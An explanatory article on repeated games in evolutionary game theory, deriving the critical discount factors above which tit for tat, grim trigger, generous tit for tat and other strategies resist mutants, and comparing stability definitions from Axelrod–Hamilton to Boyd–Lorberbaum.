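# The critical discount factor in repeated games: how expected length decides which cooperative and fair strategies are evolutionarily stable

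## What do the discount factor and evolutionary stability mean in a repeated game?

In a repeated game, the same players meet again and again, so each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Economists use repeated games to study how cooperation can arise between self-interested people, and biologists use them to study animals that keep meeting the same neighbours or partners. Evolutionary game theorists study which strategies would last in a population where successful strategies multiply and unsuccessful ones die out. Which ones last often depends on how many rounds the players can expect. Reciprocal cooperation lasts only if the expected number of rounds is above some minimum, while one fair way of sharing a resource lasts only if that number is below some maximum. These conditions can be stated exactly using the discount factor, which measures how likely the game is to continue,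 and evolutionary stability, which is the capacity of a common strategy to keep rare alternatives from spreading.

### Two stage games

The stage game is the game played in each round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. By convention, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, but both players get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

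The donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* treats as the most basic model of reciprocity, is a special case. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that the partner receives a larger benefit b; to defect is to pay nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the two games look like this:

| Own move, partner's move | Prisoner's Dilemma | Donation game |
|---|---|---|
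| Cooperate, cooperate | R = 3 | b − c = 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | S = 0 | −c = −1 |
| Defect, cooperate | T = 5 | b = 3 |
| Defect, defect | P = 1 | 0 |

In the donation game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, it lowers the payoff by 2 against a cooperator (3 instead of 5) and by 1 against a defector (0 instead of 1).

### From the chance of another round to the expected length

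The discount factor, written δ (older papers write w), is the probability that another round follows the current one. The first round always takes place, the second takes place with probability δ, and round n takes place with probability δⁿ⁻¹. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of rounds, L = 1 + δ + δ² + … Everything after the first term is δ times the whole series, so L = 1 + δL, which gives L = 1/(1−δ). Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, call this number the effective game length.

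The game ends after exactly n rounds with probability (1−δ)δⁿ⁻¹. This is a geometric distribution, so the most likely length is always one round, and even when the mean is ten rounds, most games do not last about ten.

| δ | Expected rounds | Games that end after one round | Median length | Games that outlast the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 25% | 3 | 32% |
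| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 7 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 69 | 37% |

A few very long games pull the mean up. The process is also memoryless, so players can't tell when the end is near. At δ = 0.9, a pair can expect nine more rounds whether it has just finished its first or its fiftieth.

To compare strategies, we add up the payoffs of all rounds, each weighted by the chance that the round takes place, and multiply the sum by (1−δ). If uₙ is the payoff in round n, this gives (1−δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …). Multiplying by (1−δ) is the same as dividing by the expected number of rounds, so the result is an average payoff per round. García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that this average is on the same scale as the payoffs of the single-shot game.

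A player who always defects against a partner who cooperates once and then always defects earns 5, 1, 1, 1, …, which averages 5(1−δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ per round. At δ = 0.9 that is 1.4 per round, or 14 points over an expected ten rounds. This average is the expected total divided by the expected length, which differs from the mean of the per-round scores from separate games. At δ = 0.5 the formula gives 3, but the mean of the separate scores is about 3.8, because it gives the many one-round games, each with a score of 5, the same weight as long games. The formula is the right measure for evolution because reproductive success depends on a player's total payoff.

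As δ approaches 1, the weight of the first round falls to 0 and the average in the example falls to 1. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* considers only that limit. This simplifies the analysis, but it removes the trade-off between an early gain and a later loss, and therefore any threshold that depends on the game's length.

### Continuation and impatience

Economists often use δ to measure patience instead. A player who prefers earlier payoffs values next round's payoff at a fraction of its face value, even if the next round is certain. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, combine the two meanings in one formula, δ = (1−p)/(1+r), where p is the probability that the game stops after a round and r is the interest rate for one round. The same δ can therefore describe different games. A game with p = 0.1 and no interest has δ = 0.9 and lasts ten rounds on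 average. A game that never ends also has δ = 0.9 if the interest rate is about 11% a round.

The expected length therefore equals 1/(1−δ) only if r is zero. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.05, δ is 0.857 and 1/(1−δ) is 7, although the players still meet ten times on average.

Evolutionary models use the chance of continuing and leave out impatience. Their payoffs represent offspring, or how often others copy a strategy, and the usual models add up the payoffs from all rounds before any strategy becomes more or less common. A gain in round ten therefore counts as much as a gain in round one, if round ten takes place. Players don't need preferences about time, so the theory can also cover organisms such as bacteria. It is less clear whether real animals play games of this form. *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of the field, notes that researchers have mostly studied games with either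 a set number of rounds or a constant chance of one more, and that neither obviously matches the interactions of real organisms.

People respond differently to the two meanings of δ. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) kept δ at 0.75 but varied how they produced it. In one version, each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another, for an expected four rounds. In a second version, players were certain of four rounds, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each round, and random stopping began after that, for an expected seven rounds. The two versions are equivalent for players who care only about expected earnings. Players who dislike risk would have a different critical δ, though Fréchette and Yuksel doubt that this matters at the stakes they used. Yet players cooperated more in the first version, and more of them defected throughout in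 the second, even though its games were longer. A theoretical result about δ therefore carries over most safely to settings where δ is the chance of meeting again.

### When only the expected length matters

Many calculations would give the same result if the game had a fixed number of rounds. Suppose a player earns a in the first round and k in every later round. A game of N rounds then yields a + (N−1)k, which is linear in N, so the expected payoff depends only on the mean of N. The defector with payoffs 5, 1, 1, … earns 14 points on average in a random game with a mean of ten rounds, and 14 points in a game of exactly ten. If two strategies each earn a constant payoff after the first round, the one that earns more at a fixed length also earns more on average at a random length with the same mean.

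The condition fails even when payoffs are constant from round three onward. For example, the sequence 3, 5, 1, 1 adds up to 10 in a game of exactly four rounds, but at δ = 0.75 the expected total is 9, because a quarter of the games end before the round with the payoff of 5.

When a player alternates between defecting and cooperating, fixed and random game lengths with the same mean are no longer equivalent and can even rank strategies differently. Suppose one player earns 5, 0, 5, 0, … by alternating, starting with defection, while another earns a steady 3. Over exactly two rounds, the alternating player gets 5 and the steady one gets 6. In a random game with a mean of two rounds, the alternating player expects 5/(1−δ²) = 6.67 against the same 6, because half of these games end right after the profitable first round. At a mean of three rounds, the random game gives a tie at 9 points each,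 while a game of exactly three rounds gives the alternating player 10 because it ends on a profitable move. The result depends on whether a fixed number of rounds is odd or even, whereas a random length averages over both cases.

### What a known last round changes

The arithmetic above compares strategies that ignore when the game ends. If everyone knows the game's fixed length, players can also use strategies that take the end into account, and these eliminate cooperation in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on backwards.

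In a Prisoner's Dilemma of exactly ten rounds, players who cooperate until their partner defects, and then defect for the rest of the game, earn 30 points each when paired with one another. In a population of such players, a mutant that defects only in round ten earns 32, because its partner has no later round in which to respond, so the mutant spreads. Once everyone defects in round ten, each player earns 28, and a mutant that starts defecting in round nine earns 30. Mutants that start defecting in round eight, then round seven, and so on back to the first round, spread in the same way. Each new mutant earns 2 points more than the strategy it replaces, but once it has taken over, everyone earns 2 points less than before. Eventually everyone defects in every round and earns 10.

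Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Szabó and Fáth explain that for rational players, what happens in the last round is already settled, so it adds only a constant to the payoffs of the round before, which then has the same incentives as a single game. For a simple set of strategies, *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) proves that the defecting state also stays stable in an evolving population if mutations are rare enough. García and van Veelen (2018) note in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* that the unravelling need not happen if strategies are simple machines with too few internal states to count to the last round, and that strategies other than constant defection may then be in equilibrium.

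Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of random and known length using 390 students. In half of the sessions, a four-sided die decided after each round whether the game continued. In the other half, players knew the number of rounds, which equaled the mean length of the random games. With a mean of four rounds, and after some practice, 46% of players cooperated in the first round of a random game, against 35% in a fixed one. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35% in the random games and 11% in the fixed ones, about the same as the rate among similar players in one-shot games. The difference does not seem to come from players overestimating the length of the random games, since 93% of participants in a separate check guessed the right length or one round too short. Players reacted to having a known last round, but many still began a game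 of four known rounds by cooperating, which backward induction rules out.

Models of lasting cooperation use a constant chance of continuing, δ, instead of a fixed number of rounds, mainly because players then have no known last round to reason back from.

### Residents, mutants and stability

In the basic model, the population is very large and its members meet at random. Nearly all of them use one strategy, the resident X, and a small share ε use a mutant Y. E(X, Y) is the average payoff of an X player against a Y player. A resident earns (1−ε)E(X, X) + εE(X, Y), and a mutant earns (1−ε)E(Y, X) + εE(Y, Y).

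When ε is tiny, almost every partner is a resident, so the first terms decide the matter unless they are equal. This leads to the two conditions that the biologist John Maynard Smith and the population geneticist George Price introduced in 1973. X is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every mutant Y:

1. E(X, X) ≥ E(Y, X), so that the mutant does no better against residents than they do against each other; and
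2. if the two are equal, E(X, Y) > E(Y, Y), so that the resident does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

When both players have the same options, the first condition by itself defines a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching alone. If the second condition only requires X to do "at least as well" as the mutant, X is neutrally stable. No rare mutant does better than a neutrally stable resident, but some may do equally well and become more common by chance. According to García and van Veelen, every ESS is neutrally stable and every neutrally stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse. An ESS only has to resist mutants up to some share of the population, which Szabó and Fáth call the invasion barrier. Games with two distinct roles, such as one player who offers and another who accepts, need a modified definition.

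Always defecting in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of an evolutionarily stable strategy. A defector among defectors earns 1 and a cooperating mutant earns 0, so the first condition holds strictly. The barrier doesn't matter here, because with a share ε of cooperators, defectors earn 1 + 4ε and cooperators earn 3ε, so defectors stay ahead at every share. In the donation game, their lead is always exactly 1, the cost of a donation. Always cooperating is not evolutionarily stable, because a defecting mutant earns 5 while the residents earn 3.

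In the repeated game, constant defection is neutrally stable but no longer an ESS. A mutant that defects first and then copies its partner's last move behaves exactly as constant defectors do when it is among them, so it ties with them on both ESS conditions.

### The critical discount factor

In a repeated game each payoff E depends on δ, so a stability condition that holds at one value of δ may fail at another. A critical discount factor is a value of δ at which a given strategy, or pair of strategies, gains or loses stability against a given mutant. It is a minimum threshold if the strategy is stable above it and a maximum threshold if the strategy is stable below it. To be stable against several possible mutants, a strategy has to satisfy the strictest of their thresholds.

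Each threshold δ corresponds to an expected length of 1/(1−δ) rounds, so the same increase in δ adds more rounds when δ is already high. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the expected length only from 1.11 to 1.18 rounds, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the length from 10 to 20.

The stage game's payoffs can greatly change the critical discount factor. In Fréchette and Yuksel's experiment, T was 48, P was 20 and S was 12. With R at 40, mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium for any δ above 0.29, which is an expected length of only 1.4 rounds. Lowering R to 24 raised the critical value to 0.86, or about seven rounds. Their games had a δ of 0.75, so they were long enough for cooperation when R was 40 but too short when it was 24. These thresholds are minimums for equilibrium play, which is a weaker requirement than evolutionary stability. Mandal and colleagues studied a repeated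 sharing game in which one fair arrangement is stable only below a critical length.

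## How long must a game last before reciprocal cooperation is stable?

The best-known strategy of reciprocal cooperation is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had strategies from academics and hobbyists play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. In 1981 Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton proved that once everyone in a population uses tit for tat, no rare mutant can earn more than the residents, provided that δ is high enough, and they gave the exact minimum. With the tournaments' payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the minimum is a mean of three rounds. This is far shorter than the games in either tournament, which lasted 200 rounds in the first and a mean of 289 in the second, where they ended at random with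 δ = 0.99654.

### Why only two mutants need checking

Infinitely many mutants are possible, including some whose moves depend on everything that has happened so far, but Axelrod and Hamilton's proof reduces the number that need checking to two.

Suppose a mutant meets a resident who plays tit for tat. The resident cooperates in the first round and then copies the mutant's last move, so the mutant is always in one of two situations. Either the resident is about to cooperate, as in the first round, or it is about to defect.

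Because δ is the same after every round, the expected future is the same each time a situation recurs. A move that is best in a situation once is best every time, so the mutant can do no better than to choose one move for each situation and stick to it.

That leaves very few plans. A mutant that cooperates with a partner about to cooperate never faces a partner about to defect, so it cooperates forever and earns R in every round, just as the residents do. A mutant that defects on a partner about to cooperate faces a defecting partner in the next round. If it defects then as well, it defects for the whole game. If it cooperates, the partner returns to cooperation and the mutant defects again, so it alternates between defecting and cooperating for as long as the game lasts.

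So if neither constant defection nor alternation earns more than R per round against tit for tat, no other strategy can. This argument assumes that δ is constant. In a game with a known last round, the same situation is worth less near the end than at the beginning, and the best move may change.

### The thresholds of tit for tat

Two tit-for-tat players earn R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1−δ). A constant defector earns T in the first round and P in every later one. It cannot invade if

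R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T−P), so the condition is δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

An alternating mutant earns T, S, T, S, and so on, for a total of (T + δS)/(1−δ²). It cannot invade if

R/(1−δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1−δ²).

Multiplying by 1−δ² gives R(1+δ) ≥ T + δS, so the condition is δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit for tat resists constant defection when δ is at least 1/2, but it resists a strategy that alternates between defection and cooperation only when δ is at least 2/3. It therefore needs games that last at least three rounds on average to resist both. At δ = 0.6, games average 2.5 rounds, and two tit-for-tat players average 7.5 points each per game. Against tit for tat, a constant defector averages only 6.5 points, but an alternator averages 7.8 and spreads.

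Both mutants gain 2 points by defecting against a cooperating partner (5 instead of 3), but their later losses differ. A constant defector makes this gain only in the first round and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so it breaks even when the expected number of later rounds is one. An alternating mutant loses 3 in the round after it defects (0 instead of 3), because it cooperates while its partner defects. That round occurs with probability δ, so the mutant breaks even when 3δ = 2.

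Alternation sets the higher threshold whenever T + S is greater than R + P, as it is here (5 against 4). In the donation game both sums equal b − c, and both thresholds reduce to c/b. This is because each defection against tit for tat saves c immediately and loses b in the next round, if there is one, whatever the player does in the rest of the game. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3, or an expected length of 1.5 rounds. Tit for tat is therefore stable even when two-thirds of games end after one round.

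Tit for tat has a threshold below 1 only if 2R > T + S, meaning that two players earn more by cooperating in every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. Many definitions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma include this requirement, but Fréchette and Yuksel's low-reward game, with T = 48, R = 24 and S = 12, does not meet it. The alternation formula gives a threshold of 24/12 = 2, so no length of game would make tit for tat stable there, although a different strategy could still sustain cooperation.

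When the discount factor is above tit for tat's threshold, no mutant earns more against a tit for tat population than the residents do. But unconditional cooperators earn just as much, so tit for tat is not an evolutionarily stable strategy in the strict sense.

### Other cooperative strategies have other thresholds

How long the game must last also depends on how a cooperative strategy responds to defection. The table compares five strategies that start by cooperating and keep cooperating with each other. In this comparison, generous tit for tat ignores a defection with probability q = 1/4.

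| Strategy | Minimum δ | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | (T−R)/(T−P) | 0.50 (2 rounds) | 0.33 (1.5 rounds) |
| Tit for tat | the larger of (T−R)/(T−P) and (T−R)/(R−S) | 0.67 (3 rounds) | 0.33 (1.5 rounds) |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/4 | tit for tat's minimum divided by 1−q | 0.89 (9 rounds) | 0.44 (1.8 rounds) |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (T−R)/(R−P) | 1 (never stable) | 0.50 (2 rounds) |
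| Tit for two tats | none | never stable | never stable |

A player using grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Once a mutant has defected, it can do no better than keep defecting, so it earns T once and P in every later round. No strategy that always cooperates with itself can have a lower threshold discount factor, because a constant defector playing against it gets T in the first round and at least P in each later one. Against grim trigger, the defector gets exactly P in those later rounds. The critical values of 0.29 and 0.86 in Fréchette and Yuksel's experiment come from the formula for grim trigger's threshold.

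Generous tit for tat plays like tit for tat, except that it still cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. In the donation game, a mutant that defects saves c but lowers the chance that its partner cooperates in the next round from 1 to q. The expected loss is δb(1−q), so generous tit for tat is stable if δ ≥ c/(b(1−q)). In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the same calculation gives tit for tat's two thresholds, each divided by 1−q. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, overlooking one defection in four (q = 1/4) raises the minimum length from three rounds to nine.

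Solving the formula for q gives the most generosity that a game of a given length allows, q = 1 − c/(δb). With b = 3 and c = 1, that is 1/3 in a game of two expected rounds and 0.63 in a game of ten. As δ approaches 1, the limit rises towards 1 − c/b, or 2/3. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, use this limiting value as their example of generous tit for tat, in a model with infinitely many rounds. In any game that is expected to end, constant defectors earn more than residents who forgive that often.

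Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. It therefore cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move and defects after a round in which their moves differed. Against a constant defector, it alternates between cooperation and defection, starting with cooperation, so the defector earns T, P, T, P, and so on. A population of win-stay lose-shift players resists constant defectors if R(1+δ) ≥ T + δP. A mutant that defected and then cooperated in the next round would do worse than a constant defector, because its opponent would earn T from that round and keep defecting.

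With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector among Pavlov players alternates between 5 and 1, while the residents earn a steady 3. The averages would be equal in an endless game, but the defector is ahead in any shorter one because the 5 comes first. In the donation game the threshold is c/(b−c), which is below 1 only if the benefit b is more than twice the cost c. Pavlov's reputation makes this dependence on the payoffs easy to miss. That reputation owes much to *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), which reported the strategy's unexpected success in evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection among strategies that respond at random.

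Tit for two tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, so it always cooperates with a mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating. The mutant earns T, R, T, R, and so on. At every value of δ, this beats the R, R, R, R that residents earn with each other. A longer game only gives the mutant more chances to defect without being punished.

A defector gains T−R immediately, and only losses in later rounds can outweigh that gain. A more forgiving response can make those losses smaller or less likely, so the game must last longer to make defection unprofitable. But in the donation game, tit for tat has the same threshold as grim trigger, even though only tit for tat forgives a defector. To restore cooperation with a tit-for-tat player, the defector has to cooperate for a round while its partner defects. At the threshold, its loss in that round exactly cancels the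 benefit of renewed cooperation. Generous tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift let a constant defector gain again without first taking that loss.

### Mistakes, and whether to retaliate

All these thresholds assume that players never make mistakes. If they do, the strategies that are stable in the shortest games can perform badly against themselves. Baek and colleagues include a small probability that a player makes the opposite of the intended move. Two grim-trigger players then defect almost all the time, because a single mistake ends their cooperation for good. When one of two win-stay lose-shift players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other until another mistake interrupts the pattern. They alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, so each averages 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 they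 would get from mutual cooperation.

In Baek and colleagues' simulations, when cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, generosity helped cooperation among strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. Under the same condition, win-stay lose-shift did best where players could also take their own last move into account. Forgiveness thus has a benefit that the error-free thresholds leave out. One drawback is that forgiving strategies need the extra rounds shown in the table.

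Mistakes also raise the question of whether a tit-for-tat player should retaliate after a partner has defected once. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined this using subgame perfection, a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if neither player could gain by switching strategy after any sequence of moves, including sequences the strategies would never produce.

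Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ is 0.9, well above tit for tat's threshold, and one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. If the other retaliates as the strategy requires, the two start taking turns defecting, and the player who retaliates can expect 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on, for an expected total of 26.3 points. By overlooking the defection once, that player would restore cooperation and expect 30. Retaliating is worthwhile only when δ is at most 2/3, while resisting the alternating mutant requires δ to be at least 2/3, so both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3.

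Kalai and colleagues showed that even this is not enough for a general Prisoner's Dilemma. If R is 1 and P is 0, tit for tat is subgame perfect only when T = 1/(1−δ) and S = −δ/(1−δ). These are the rescaled payoffs of a donation game in which δ is exactly c/b. With these payoffs, every sequence of moves earns the same against tit for tat, so neither player has a reason to deviate. They also proved that if at least one player responds only to the partner's past moves, without randomising, the only pair of strategies that remains subgame perfect when δ varies even slightly is for both players to always defect.

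Kalai and colleagues concluded that this seems to rule out such cooperative equilibria as reasonable solutions. This objection is serious for players who think ahead and sometimes make mistakes. It matters less for an evolving population without mistakes, where tit-for-tat residents never have to retaliate against each other and Axelrod and Hamilton's thresholds remain correct.

### What newer work on reactive strategies adds

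Tit for tat and generous tit for tat are reactive strategies, which have a fixed first move and then respond only to the partner's last move. After the first move, two probabilities define any reactive strategy for the donation game. The player cooperates with probability p_C if the partner has just cooperated and p_D if the partner has just defected. Tit for tat has (p_C, p_D) = (1, 0), and generous tit for tat has (1, q).

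Against a reactive player, a partner who cooperates loses c now and raises the chance of receiving b in the next round from p_D to p_C. The partner therefore does better by cooperating if δb(p_C − p_D) is greater than c. The difference p_C − p_D measures how strongly the reactive player responds, and it can't exceed 1, so the threshold for δ can't be lower than c/b.

Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, extend the analysis to additive games with any finite number of actions. In an additive game, a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the partner's. They identify every reactive strategy that is a best response to itself. Each action that such a strategy uses against itself must earn the same payoff when repeated forever against the strategy, and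 no other action repeated forever may earn more.

In the ordinary donation game, this yields three groups of equilibria. Cooperative equilibria have p_C = 1 and p_D ≤ 1 − c/b. Defecting equilibria have p_D = 0 and p_C ≤ c/b. In the third group, players mix both actions with p_C − p_D = c/b, so every partner earns the same payoff whatever they do.

Lesigang and colleagues model the game without discounting and compare average payoffs over infinitely many rounds, so their result describes the limit as δ approaches 1 and gives no minimum length. For additive games, however, the result is easy to extend to a finite expected length. A player's action affects a reactive partner only in the next round, which takes place with probability δ, so the loss that follows a defection must be 1/δ times as large as in an endless game. The cooperative condition becomes p_D ≤ 1 − c/(δb), which is the limit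 on generosity derived above.

The larger set of actions matters because players can defect partially. Lesigang and colleagues study a game in which players can give up 1 unit of payoff to cooperate fully, give up 0.5 to cooperate moderately, or defect. For full cooperation to be an equilibrium in an endless game, a player must return at least 0.5 less benefit to a partner who cooperates moderately and at least 1 less to one who defects. At δ = 0.5, both minimum reductions double. A player who ignored small shortfalls could be exploited by partners who always contributed slightly less, much as a tit-for-two-tats player can be exploited by partners who alternate between cooperating and defecting.

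They also simulated which equilibria arise when 100 players imitate successful strategies and new reactive strategies appear at random. When full cooperation gave the partner only slightly more than moderate cooperation's benefit of 2, equilibria of moderate cooperation were the most common. Full cooperation replaced them as its benefit rose. Strategies that give every partner the same payoff were the easiest to invade and seldom lasted, so being an equilibrium does not guarantee that a strategy will last, even in an endless game.

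Other recent results share the same limit. *Reactive Strategies* (2021) uses long-run averages to characterise the equilibria among reactive strategies that always randomise, for every game with two players and two actions. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) let players respond to the partner's last two or three moves. They find that when players respond to the last two moves in the donation game, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the probability of cooperating is at most 1 − c/b after the partner defects twice. After one defection and one cooperation, that probability must average at most 1 − c/(2b) over the two possible orders.

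Tit for two tats fails the condition on mixed moves because its users always cooperate after a single defection. In an endless game with b = 3 and c = 1, it would be enough for them to cooperate with probability 5/6 after a single defection and at most 2/3 after two. A strategy can therefore tolerate most single defections and remain an equilibrium, as long as it doesn't tolerate all of them.

*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) gives discount-factor thresholds for control over payoffs, not for evolutionary stability. A player enforces a payoff relation if it holds whatever the partner does, for example by keeping the partner's average payoff at a fixed value. The paper calculates the minimum δ for enforcing such relations in a donation game with two ways of helping, one that gives 3 at a cost of 1 and another that gives 4 at a cost of 2.5. Reactive strategies can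 enforce every enforceable relation in this game, and the minimum δ varies smoothly across relations. In the ordinary donation game, keeping the partner's payoff fixed requires δ(p_C − p_D) = c/b, which is possible only if δ is at least c/b, the same threshold as for stable reciprocity.

### Illness, age and the end of cooperation

Axelrod and Hamilton intended their threshold to explain behaviour in nature. They took δ to depend on how long individuals live, how much they move around and how healthy they are. If one partner falls ill, the chance of another meeting drops. Once it is below the threshold, reciprocating is no longer advantageous, and both partners should become less cooperative. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a pair whose δ fell from 0.9 to 0.6 would drop below the threshold, because it could now expect only 2.5 rounds, including the current one.

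They expected ageing to have the same effect, but sudden illness fits the model better because the formula assumes a constant δ and ageing is predictable. If both partners stop cooperating at a known age, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and cooperation can unravel backwards as it does in a game with a known last round.

Some of Axelrod and Hamilton's examples rest on observed behaviour. Territorial male birds react more aggressively to a recorded song from a stranger than to one from a neighbour, whom they will meet again, though a stranger may also provoke more aggression because it is looking for a territory to take. Certain sea bass, which are both male and female, take turns laying eggs and fertilising them, and pairs tend to split up if one fish does not do its share. They spawn up to ten times a day with only a few eggs each time, which turns one large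 exchange into a game of many rounds. These observations agree with the theory, but Axelrod and Hamilton did not measure payoffs or δ, so they could not check whether δ was above the threshold for any of these animals.

Their comparison of two kinds of freshwater hydra has a similar weakness. In one species, algae live permanently in the animal's tissues in a stable partnership and pass to its offspring through the egg. In species without transmission through the egg, the algae behave more like parasites. Cooperation accompanies lasting association in this comparison, but algae that pass to a host's offspring benefit from a healthy host even if the host never retaliates. Axelrod and Hamilton acknowledged that nobody knew whether partners in such associations could respond to defection.

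Axelrod and Hamilton's medical examples are conjecture. They suggested that normally harmless gut bacteria cause sepsis after the gut is perforated because their interaction with a badly injured host is likely to end soon. But bacteria that leak into the wrong part of the body could cause these infections without any change of strategy. They also proposed that some cancers might begin when viruses hidden in the genome lose their chance of passing to the host's offspring. Finally, they proposed that chromosomes compete to enter the egg cell as a mother ages, which would help to explain why Down's syndrome becomes more common. For that to work, chromosomes in one developing egg would have to detect a defection in another, and Axelrod and Hamilton called this "pure speculation".

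## Is any strategy strictly stable once the game is long enough?

If players never make mistakes, no strategy is strictly stable, however long the game is. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) must do strictly better than every mutant, and in a repeated game some mutants always tie. Rare mistakes can break these ties. Some cooperative strategies then become evolutionarily stable above a critical discount factor, though tit for tat does not.

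### Why some mutants always tie

Tit for tat ties with unconditional cooperation because the two strategies differ only in how they respond to defection, and nobody defects in a population of both. Constant defection likewise ties with suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

Every pure strategy (one that never randomises) has mutants of this kind. Two players who use it always produce the same sequence of moves. A mutant can follow that sequence but respond differently if its partner departs from it. Such a mutant exists whenever a second round is possible, so raising δ can't remove it. García and van Veelen trace the finding that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no ESS to Selten and Hammerstein (1984).

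### How a third strategy turns a tie into an advantage

A tie between two strategies matters because one may do better than the other when further strategies appear in the population. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that no pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, and that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity.

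Any pure strategy X can be shown to have this weakness. Let Z be a rare strategy whose first move differs from X's. Because X is pure, its round-two response to Z's opening is fixed. Let Y be a mutant that plays like X against X and Y players, but responds to Z's opening with the opposite move in round two and defects from then on. From round three on, Z cooperates with partners who responded as Y does and defects against those who responded as X does. Y therefore earns T in each of those rounds, while X earns at most P.

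If X's response in round two was to cooperate, Y gains in that round too, because it defects. If X's response was to defect, Y gives up T−R in round two when Z cooperates there, or P−S when Z defects. Since Z can be of either type, only the smaller loss matters. Y comes out ahead if

δ(T−P)/(1−δ) > the smaller of T−R and P−S.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this holds for every δ above 1/5, an expected length of 1.25 rounds. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it holds above 1/4. In shorter games no later reward can make up for a single act of cooperation, so constant defection does at least as well as any other strategy against every possible partner. Tit for tat resists defectors only when δ is at least 2/3 in the first game and 1/3 in the second. Any game that long is therefore also long enough for some third strategy to give one of tit for tat's neutral mutants an advantage.

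A more familiar trio makes the same point. Suppose that tit for two tats has joined a tit-for-tat population, where it ties, and that a few players of suspicious tit for tat then appear. A tit-for-tat player who meets one of them earns S, T, S, T, and so on, because the two take turns defecting. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the opening defection, the partner copies that cooperation, and the payoffs are S, R, R, R, and so on. Tit for two tats earns more if

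S + δR/(1−δ) > (S + δT)/(1−δ²),

which simplifies to δ > (T−R)/(R−S).

This is the same value above which tit for tat resists a mutant that alternates between defection and cooperation, because both cases compare a steady R with a sequence that alternates between T and S. A game long enough to make alternation unprofitable for the mutant also makes it unprofitable for a tit-for-tat player stuck alternating with suspicious tit for tat. At δ = 0.9, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit for two tats earns an average of 27 points against suspicious tit for tat, and tit for tat earns 23.7.

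### Two theorems, two definitions

Axelrod and Hamilton proved that tit for tat is stable in long games, and Boyd and Lorberbaum argued that no pure strategy is. Both can be right because they define stability differently. Kuhn (2025), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, explains how the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak related the definitions. All four definitions require that no mutant earns more against the resident than the resident earns against itself, but they differ in what they require of a mutant that earns the same.

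| Definition | Further requirement when a mutant ties | Can a strategy meet it in a long game? |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | None | Yes |
| Bendor and Swistak (neutral stability) | The resident does at least as well against the mutant as the mutant does against itself | Yes |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | The resident does at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy | No |
| Maynard Smith (ESS) | The resident does strictly better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself | No |

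Bendor and Swistak also showed that a strategy meets their payoff condition exactly when it survives any small enough invasion, even by several mutants at once, under the replicator dynamics. In this standard model, a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. They also showed that a strategy meets Boyd and Lorberbaum's payoff condition exactly when it survives such invasions under any rule of evolution.

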